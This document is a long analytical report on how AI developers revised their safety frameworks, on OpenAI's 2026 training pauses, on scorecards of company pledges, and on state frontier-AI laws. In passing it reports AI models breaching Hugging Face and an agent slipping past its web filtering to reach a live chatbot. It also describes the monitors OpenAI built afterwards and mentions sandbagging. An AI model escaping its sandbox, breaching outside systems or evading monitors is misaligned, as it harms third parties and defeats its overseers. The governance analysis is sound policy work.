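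OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025, the day before it released its o3 reasoning model. It said that it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep pace, and that it expected its models to become capable of severe harm soon. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to focus more sharply on the risks that matter most.

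To narrow its focus, OpenAI introduced five criteria for the risks it tracks: each must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI then dropped persuasion, which it had tracked since 2023, because it did not meet all five criteria. It said it would deal with political manipulation through its usage policies and investigations of misuse.

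OpenAI set the test and decided that persuasion failed it in the same document, which makes the reasoning hard to check. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* found the reasoning unconvincing, noting that the old Critical threshold for persuasion described a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Such a model could plausibly cause harm on the scale OpenAI had in mind. A better argument for the change is that no current model came close to the threshold, but that would also have justified keeping it, since it would have imposed no burden.

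Google DeepMind did the opposite. In September 2025, it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework and extended its safety reviews to some large internal deployments. OpenAI covered manipulation again in May 2026, in the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote to meet Californian and European rules. Outside pressure thus led OpenAI to restore there roughly what it had removed from its voluntary framework.

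OpenAI tightened other parts of the 2025 text. It made AI self-improvement its own category and began studying sandbagging, in which a model performs differently under testing than in real use. It also required safeguards against misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions, for some large internal deployments. The newsletter AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the new version "clearly better" than the old one, mainly for that last change. It still judged the new version totally inadequate, partly because OpenAI didn't say how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked, so almost any safeguard could pass.

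### A floor set by the least careful rival

The 2025 framework also added a clause that lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they are.

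These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's second version, especially the duty to announce the change. But the clause ties OpenAI's minimum to the worst behaviour in the industry. Suppose safeguards could be scored, and OpenAI's safeguards score 8 out of 10 when a rival releases a similar model with safeguards that score 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. If every careful developer had the same clause, they could all drop to 4 because of one company.

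The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but it gets easier to satisfy once a dangerous model is available with weak safeguards, because a second such model adds less to the total risk. GovAI's worry about Anthropic's old escape clause applies here too, because the company that wants to proceed also estimates how much risk doing so would add.

Anthropic's current approach avoids a formal downward adjustment by promising less to begin with, which is easier for readers to understand. But OpenAI's clause keeps the stronger safeguards as the default until OpenAI publicly says otherwise, so critics can hold the company to those safeguards.

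### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's Critical rule had its first real test in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns.

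OpenAI stopped work in stages. Right after the Hugging Face breach, it halted the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or reach the internet. The two-week training pause covered reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models meant for release. In mid-August, OpenAI had yet to move many Astra workloads to more secure systems, although some Astra training and testing continued where it met the new requirements.

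It is hard to say whether this satisfied the framework, which required a halt only until OpenAI had "specified" safeguards that met a Critical standard. The 2025 text didn't define that standard, and a safeguard can be specified before it works. OpenAI could therefore continue some development and argue that it had complied. It designated Astra as Critical under the existing text, without first making the update it had expected to make.

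Still, the threshold appears to have influenced what the company did. OpenAI tied extra monitoring to the finding of August 7 and said the wider security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. The monitoring uses detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm; otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

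These rules are stricter and cost money to follow, which is sometimes what learning should produce. They also came after a model that OpenAI had not been monitoring broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company had not monitored the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin. OpenAI said the new safeguards were not simply a reaction to the breach, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported, but acknowledged that the breach had made the work more urgent.

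The next pause was broader. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The company said the incident had "exposed a gap" in its controls (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). It stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Training resumed on October 1 (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026).

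OpenAI paused this second time because an assumption behind its safety argument had turned out to be false, not because of a capability threshold. That was a good reason to pause, but its framework didn't anticipate it. The company also set its own terms for resuming, promising to restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It wasn't obeying a federal order, since Donald Trump said that same week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", although lawmakers and experts were pressing the industry to slow down.

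OpenAI also held back a finished product. On September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

### Safety cases without a new framework

On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is a full argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. A threshold rule lets a developer continue until a test shows danger, whereas a safety case requires the developer to show that the risk is acceptable before continuing.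 This would be much more demanding in Karnofsky's grey zone, where nobody can show either that a system is dangerous or that its risk is acceptable.

OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify them. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its practice as of November 18, frontier training now runs without live internet access. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. OpenAI said the stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

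The rewritten Preparedness Framework does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026, more than three months after OpenAI announced it. A charitable reading is that OpenAI is trying new practices before writing them down, to avoid repeating the mistake of setting rules for models nobody has seen. But it released another Astra model in November while the rules for such models were still under revision. Constantin and Axios both reported that most of the existing framework dates from 2023.

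### What the dates can prove

| Date | Change | Stated reason | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | RSP 2.0 allows more time between tests | Avoid rushed testing | Anthropic had missed a testing deadline |
| April 2025 | OpenAI drops persuasion and adds a competitor clause | Focus on severe harm; allow for less careful rivals | It released o3 the next day |
| May 2025 | RSP 2.2 excludes more insiders | Described as a minor revision | ASL-3 applied for the first time eight days later |
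| February 2026 | RSP 3.0 drops the pause commitment | Acting alone would not work; costly triggers discouraged candour | Opus 4.6 was close to the lower AI research threshold |
| August 2026 | OpenAI announces a rewrite | The old text no longer fitted its models | Astra was near Critical, and a model had breached Hugging Face |

Each change came around the time the old rule started to matter. This timing is weaker evidence of pressure than it seems. A developer finds out that a test is ambiguous when a model gets near the threshold, which is also when the rule becomes burdensome, so both learning and pressure would lead developers to change the rule at that point.

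Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company revising its framework because it learned something would do so near a threshold 80 percent of the time, and a company revising it under pressure would do so 90 percent of the time. If the two explanations seemed equally likely at first, seeing a revision near a threshold would raise the probability of pressure only from 50 percent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 percent.

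What the company changed can be more informative. Suppose a company revising its framework because of what it has learned would remove a rule's consequence, as well as repair its test, 30 percent of the time, and a company revising under pressure would do so 70 percent of the time. Seeing the consequence removed would then raise the probability of pressure from 50 to 70 percent. Anyone persuaded by the argument against one developer pausing alone would put the first figure above 30 percent, and would learn less from Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment. The narrowing of ASL-3 is harder to defend with that argument, because Anthropic's difficulty with insiders had little to do with what its rivals were doing.

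Dates help readers check a company's account of events. For example, Anthropic could not plausibly say that reaching the lower AI research threshold was a distant prospect when the company removed it, because its own log from two weeks earlier shows otherwise.

The same caution applies to actions that look responsible. OpenAI's September pause came hours after it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. Anthropic announced its pause while preparing to sell shares to the public. Both companies may have acted out of concern for safety, and both also had reputations to protect. A pause meant to protect a company's reputation can still reduce risk, but the company may not repeat it once public attention moves elsewhere.

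### Unannounced changes and the people who look for them

A change log contains only what the company chooses to list. In April 2025, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that OpenAI had narrowed a commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models without listing this among its announced changes. Fine-tuning is extra training that can make a model better at a particular task, including a harmful one. The new text mentions such testing for cases where OpenAI releases a model's weights. This is somewhat reasonable, since outsiders can retrain a model most freely when they have its weights, but readers who relied on the change log would not have known that the commitment had changed.

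GovAI found a similar gap in RSP 3.0. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks, along with its references to cyber operations, without explaining why in the new policy. GovAI guesses that Anthropic had come to think catastrophic harm from these sources unlikely. Cyber had never been a full category in the RSP, only a capability under "active assessment". Within six months, OpenAI had paused training because of cyberattack capability, and Anthropic had said that its own models had breached real systems during testing, as Axios reported. If Anthropic had explained the changes in February, outsiders could now better judge whether it had misread the risk or moved it to another document.

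A few outside groups compare versions of the frameworks. METR keeps its index of published policies, the AGORA database stores and summarises AI governance documents, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, monitors companies' policies for edits. They need two versions of the same document to make a comparison, but many of OpenAI's newest and strictest practices, including the monitoring requirement and the ban on live internet access during training, appear in blog posts outside the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI relaxed one of these practices, it might not have to change any text that these groups track.

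## Scored reviews of frameworks and voluntary pledges

Comparing two versions of an SDF can show whether it got stricter or weaker, but not whether it was good to begin with. Several groups have tried to assess this with scores. Some score what companies promise and others score what companies can show they have done, and the same company can score quite differently on the two.

### Scores for promises

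In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, published the most detailed scoring of developers' promises, which they revised in 2026. They scored twelve SDFs against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

An SDF scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% for a partial treatment, 75% for a detailed one and 100% for a flawless one, and a few intermediate scores are possible. A commitment worded "we may consider" scores lower than one worded "we will". The four groups of criteria cover identifying risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable, reducing the risks, and governance. Each group counts for a quarter of the total. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on the four groups, for an overall score of 34%.

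That was the highest total. OpenAI got 33 percent and G42, based in Abu Dhabi, got 24. Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. These scores are low partly because the benchmark compares a young field with industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54 percent if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion. At least one AI company has already put each of those provisions in writing, so it is hard to argue that they are impossible to promise.

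The gap is widest in governance, where the best provisions combined score 75 percent and the median score is 20 percent. AI companies could readily adopt board risk committees and internal auditors, which are long established elsewhere. Other gaps may be harder to close. No company stated how much risk it would accept in terms of both probability and severity, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to estimate the probabilities.

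### Who promises an audit

The table gives the scores for three kinds of oversight, alongside the totals.

| Company | Total | Internal audit | External review | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 90% | 10% or less |
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
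| xAI | 16% | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Microsoft | 18% | 50% | 10% | 10% or less |

G42 scored 90% for promising annual external audits of its compliance with its SDF, plus outside advice on its assessments of capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic promised a review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". OpenAI promised outside validation of its security controls and outside stress-testing of its safeguards, but no external check on whether it follows its framework. The two highest scores were therefore mainly for compliance reviews, while OpenAI's 50% was for parts of a substantive audit. Someone who cares more about whether the safeguards work could reasonably rank OpenAI first.

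All twelve companies scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. A company could suppress an outside auditor's findings without breaking any promise in its SDF.

According to a footnote in the study, SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which may partly explain G42's high mark. The study does publish the quotation and reasoning behind every mark, so readers can check the scoring.

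### Why a good score is weak evidence of good conduct

xAI scored 75% for its commitments to tell the public about risks. Yet it had released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a document much like a system card, despite having promised to share evaluation results. An early draft of xAI's framework also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack capability, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them.

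Some companies can also make promises more easily than others, because a promise to stop at a dangerous threshold restricts a company very little if its models are nowhere near it. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers scored highest. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, or that these companies face less pressure to carry out what they write.

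A company with strong safeguards can also score badly because it describes them poorly. And companies get credit for making a promise even if it is a poor one. A company can score well for setting thresholds that are too high to catch anything, or for promising to hire auditors who turn out to lack expertise.

Several of the scored texts are also out of date. The researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP and gave it 50% on halting development, partly because of a pause commitment that version 3.0 removed. They did not score OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which came out in May 2026, and OpenAI has since announced a rewrite of the framework they did score.

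Google DeepMind and xAI changed their frameworks during the scoring, and some of their scores fell as a result. xAI dropped a commitment to have external teams test its safeguards and replaced "would" with "may" in many places. Google DeepMind's third version added the threshold for manipulation, but it also removed the names of the councils that oversee the framework and made several thresholds vaguer. For example, the earlier text illustrated "substantially accelerating" AI research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace, while the new text refers only to "historical rates". Neither company clearly justified the weaker passages.

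### Did companies keep their 2023 promises to the White House?

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, on subjects such as testing models with outsiders, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met them.

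The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI met 25 of the 30, or 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 77 percent. Apple, the last to sign, met 13 percent. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and eleven scored zero. The second-lowest average, 34 percent, was for offering rewards to outsiders who report flaws.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so these figures don't show that companies broke nearly half of their promises. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Security is the clearest example of why a company might keep a promise without publishing evidence, because it has good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company disclosed enough to meet each of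 the security indicators.

Some of the high marks are generous. Companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many of them got full marks because they don't make models that produce either. All sixteen got credit for having an information-sharing forum because they had joined a government consortium. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

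The pledges were hard to score because wording such as "advance privacy" is open to interpretation. Two researchers marked every item separately and disagreed on 117 of the 480 marks, which the whole team then settled by discussion. Two people guessing at random would have disagreed on about 240, so the marks do contain real information.

The study also has no baseline for what companies would have done without a pledge. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but Wang and colleagues note that the market gives companies reason to do this, and most would surely have done so anyway. It would be more informative to know whether the pledges led companies to do anything burdensome. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after signing a pledge, stating what they did for each commitment and what they changed.

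### The Seoul commitments

The evidence on the 2024 Seoul commitments is cruder. Stelling and colleagues list twelve companies that kept their promise to publish an SDF and six that did not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) still had not published one in June 2026.

Publishing a framework was the easier promise to keep, because a very thin document was enough, as Cohere's 8% score suggests. The signatories had also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. On that promise, no SDF in the December 2025 scoring got more than 50%, and eight of the twelve got 25% or less. So most of the companies that published on time still had not made the central promise of Seoul a firm rule.

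### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses both the promises and the conduct of nine companies. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, from public documents, news reports and a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, covering 37 indicators.

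Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 out of 4.3 (a C+). OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ for its preparations against existential risks.

The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges of unilateral pauses. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", though the panel still gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade, a B-. Reviewers also found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid some of their outside testers, and OpenAI disclosed that external testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use.

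Anthropic scored 75% for promising external review. Six months later, one reviewer wrote that it had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". The two judgements are compatible because Anthropic had promised a check on whether it followed its procedures, while the reviewer was looking for outside verification of its model tests. But someone who saw only the 75% would have got the wrong impression of how much outsiders had checked.

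The method is public, with the evidence and grading sheets in an appendix, but reporting the grades to decimal places overstates their precision. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are true. Some indicators have little to do with safety practice, such as whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now. The institute added two indicators and a new panel member for this edition, so small changes since the last one, such as OpenAI's fall from C+ to C, may not mean much.

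### The White House Accord

The next large pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is too new to score. Donald Trump and six companies signed it on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later White House statements list as SpaceX.

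The two-page accord describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside "auditor or evaluator" checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the rest. This would go well beyond what several signatories had put in their SDFs. OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia all received 0% for internal audit in the December 2025 scoring.

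The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies agreed a timetable with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) set it out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
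| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Faisal (2026) pointed out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing a date. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The companies probably still have some incentive to keep their promise, because the president can cause them trouble in other ways, but only as long as he continues to care about the accord.

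A bigger problem is that "auditor" could cover very different kinds of reviewer. An accounting firm that checks whether staff filled in the right forms and a team of researchers that spends months trying to defeat the safeguards would both seem to qualify. The audit is meant to establish whether the controls are "working", which suggests the second, but the accord also allows an "evaluator" instead of an auditor, which makes the requirement even looser. The timetable sets no date for the auditor to finish, according to Stan. It also has companies hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the auditors to check against.

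We should know by early January whether the companies met the first deadlines, but they are explicitly required to announce only the roadmap. Most of the signatories already have staff who monitor model safety, so they could meet the first commitment by renaming a team. The 2023 pledges were hard to score for much the same reasons. For a useful test of the accord, each company would need to name its auditor, publish what it asked the auditor to examine, and release the findings.

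### Thresholds shared among developers

In a more ambitious proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, OpenAI called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According to an AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds, and at each one they would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model.

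Companies would need a common way to tell when a model had reached a threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged rivals to adopt a measure called perplexity, according to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

**perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)**

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better.

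Perplexity is harder for a developer to dispute than whether a model gives "meaningful" help to a novice. But the score depends on the text used, and a model trained on that text will seem better than it is. Perplexity also tracks general ability more closely than danger. Two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in their ability to hack, depending on their later training. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests, which helps, although those tests would again require some judgement.

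The proposal addresses the right problem. OpenAI's competitor clause lets its safeguards fall towards those of its least careful rival, whereas a shared threshold would hold everyone to the same minimum. The proposal would still need enforcement. In the earlier example of two developers, X gains 1 by proceeding whatever Y does, so a penalty greater than 1 would make both pause. If Y is behind and gets only 0.5 from a joint pause, it gains 3.5 by proceeding while X stops, so the penalty would have to exceed 3.5. The developers with the most to gain from breaking the agreement would therefore need the strongest deterrent, and they may be the least willing to sign.

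OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or what a developer must do to pass it. The Future of Life Institute had criticised earlier calls for a joint pause, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, for similar gaps. Those calls didn't define what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide. The accord's signatories, which include no Chinese developers, have at least agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, so they have somewhere to negotiate.

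In September, OpenAI wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and called for mandatory national rules.

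## What the laws fix and what they let developers change

California, New York and Illinois each have a law requiring the largest developers to publish an SDF and follow it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as using "the same core regulatory template", most of which came from California. Under that template, the state can punish a developer for breaking its SDF, but the developer can still rewrite it. The European Union goes further because its regulators can dispute whether a developer's safeguards are good enough.

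### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. Most duties in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) fall on a "large frontier developer", a company with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish an SDF, which the act calls a frontier AI framework.

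The SDF must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards, using outside assessors, protecting unreleased model weights, and managing the risks of models it uses internally. A developer that never uses outside assessors could apparently comply by saying so. *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, confirms that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". Developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

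A developer must review its SDF at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new text with a justification within 30 days. The act doesn't define "material" or set a standard for the justification, and nobody outside the company has to approve the change. The developer also doesn't have to keep its old SDFs, because the act's five-year retention rule covers only information that the developer has redacted from a published document.

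SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from a developer's models, about how it manages that risk, and about whether a large developer follows its SDF. The ban doesn't cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A large developer that makes a banned statement, breaks its own SDF or fails to publish a required document faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can sue to recover.

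According to the committee's analysis, legislators narrowed earlier drafts of the bill to address opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. They also let developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use instead of publishing their assessments.

### Weakening a rule the day before a release

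Suppose a developer promises in its SDF that an outside team will spend four weeks before release trying to defeat the safeguards of any model above its biological threshold. On March 1, the chief executive changes "will" to "may" in that promise. On March 2, the company releases such a model without the outside test and discloses this in the system card. On March 30, it publishes the new SDF and explains that its rivals don't run such tests and that it couldn't spare four weeks.

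This is probably lawful. The developer has to comply with its SDF, and by March 2 its SDF no longer required the test. It published the new text and a justification within 30 days, and SB 53 doesn't rule out lack of time as a justification. The act also requires developers releasing a model to disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the developer did so in the system card.

The attorney general could argue that a developer must comply with the SDF it has published, which on March 2 was still the old one. The company would reply that the 30-day window makes sense only if a new SDF can take effect before the company publishes it. The company's reading fits the wording better, but a court might not like letting a developer keep its real rules secret for a month.

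The ban on misleading statements gives the attorney general a stronger argument. For four weeks, the company sold a model that hadn't gone through a test the company still promised on its website but no longer required. The honest system card would help the company's defence, but many people would read only the SDF. A careful company would avoid the problem by publishing the new SDF on March 1, which would make the release lawful on almost any reading.

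Now suppose the company releases the model on March 1 and amends its SDF on March 2. It has broken its SDF, and the later amendment doesn't undo that. SB 53 has no equivalent of the 30-day right to cure that Anthropic proposed in July 2025. The model, the missing test, and the danger to the public are the same as before, but this time the company has committed a violation.

SB 53 therefore penalizes a developer that violates its current framework, but does little to stop the developer from adopting a weaker one. In the earlier inequality, mandatory publication raises p, the chance that outsiders notice the change, but leaves L, the legal cost of making it, close to zero.

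The law does limit the reasons a developer can give for a change. Suppose a company publishes a statement that it dropped an outside test because the test had proved uninformative, but internal emails show that it did so to beat a rival to market. The company has then probably made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. An attorney general who obtained the emails could determine whether the company was learning or responding to pressure, which outsiders usually can't. But the company could avoid this legal risk by admitting the real reason or keeping its explanation vague.

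Even for a clear breach, the fine is small. The maximum for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The act also leaves open how to count violations, so releasing one model without the required test might count as one violation or many. A lawsuit could still hurt the company more than the fine, because it would expose internal documents and show customers and investors that the company doesn't keep its word.

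### How the state would find out

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. Some secrecy is sensible, since details of what a safety filter misses would help attackers. But a developer could also redact the one number that would let outsiders check a threshold. The act has no clause giving the state a right to the unredacted text, so the attorney general would have to use more general investigative powers to obtain it.

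Employees are the most likely to know about a breach. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

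Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the employee who made the report every month and share reports with officers and directors at least every quarter, except those accused in the report. If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that the report contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

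An employee who objects to a weaker SDF has less protection. In the example, a safety researcher who warned the attorney general on March 1 that the company was dropping the outside test would not have been reporting a violation. To be protected, she would have needed reasonable cause to believe there was a specific and substantial danger, which is hard to establish when the test that might have revealed it never took place. The new protections also don't cover disclosures to journalists, and legislators removed contractors from the bill.

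### What New York took out

New York considered much stronger rules. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, was introduced by Senator Andrew Gounardes in March 2025 and at that point required a yearly independent audit. The attorney general could have read the auditor's full report on request. Employees and contractors could have reported a substantial risk of critical harm "regardless of the employer's compliance with applicable law", which would have covered the researcher in the example. The maximum penalty was 5 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the developer's frontier models, rising to 15 percent for later violations. A company that had spent $2 billion on that computing could have been fined $100 million for a first violation.

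Opponents objected especially to the audits. The R Street Institute's May 2025 letter, *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, argued that audits and other reviews would add "considerable friction and delay" and burden newer companies most. The concern about delay is reasonable, but the one about newer companies is weaker because the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models.

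Legislators dropped the audits and employee protections from the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) before passing it that June. The passed version still banned developers from releasing a model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The attorney general could seek a court order and penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Developers would also have had to keep a private archive of their SDFs, with a dated record of every revision, for as long as the model was in use plus five years.

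Most of this was dropped in negotiations with the governor, who signed the bill in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the amendment replaced much of the text with language from California's law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the court orders and the record of revisions. It cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

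Losing the ban on unreasonably risky releases matters most here. Under the June 2025 text, the March 2 release might have been illegal however the company rewrote its SDF, because a court would have asked whether the release itself was unreasonably risky. The ban's drawback was that developers would have had to guess what a judge would consider unreasonable, often when nobody could show whether a model was dangerous.

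The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has no whistleblower section, but it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. The office may consider further reporting and publication requirements, including making developers send it their SDFs. It could perhaps use its rulemaking power to bring back a record of revisions, but using that power to set minimum safeguards would be much harder.

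### Illinois and the yearly audit

Illinois revived the audit requirement with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to have an SDF and hire an auditor start in January 2028.

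The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The auditor must have experience working with technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings, although it chooses the auditor and pays it. The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking.

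The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The audit is a compliance review, so the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the SDF is strict enough. If the Illinois law applied to the example, the auditor would note the March 1 amendment and the March 30 justification, and could well report that the developer had substantially complied. The audit would be more useful if the developer had released the model first and then backdated the amendment, because the developer would have to deceive an auditor with access to its records.

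The state sees less than the auditor does. The developer sends the state a redacted report and, even on request, only has to give it access to a redacted version. But the act exempts unredacted audit reports that the state holds from public-records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected the state to obtain some.

Yearly audits may also encourage vaguer SDFs. An auditor can check a promise of four weeks' testing, but a company that writes only "we may use outside testers" can pass without using any. Illinois does not require SDFs to be precise enough to audit. New York's original bill required enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed its own protocol.

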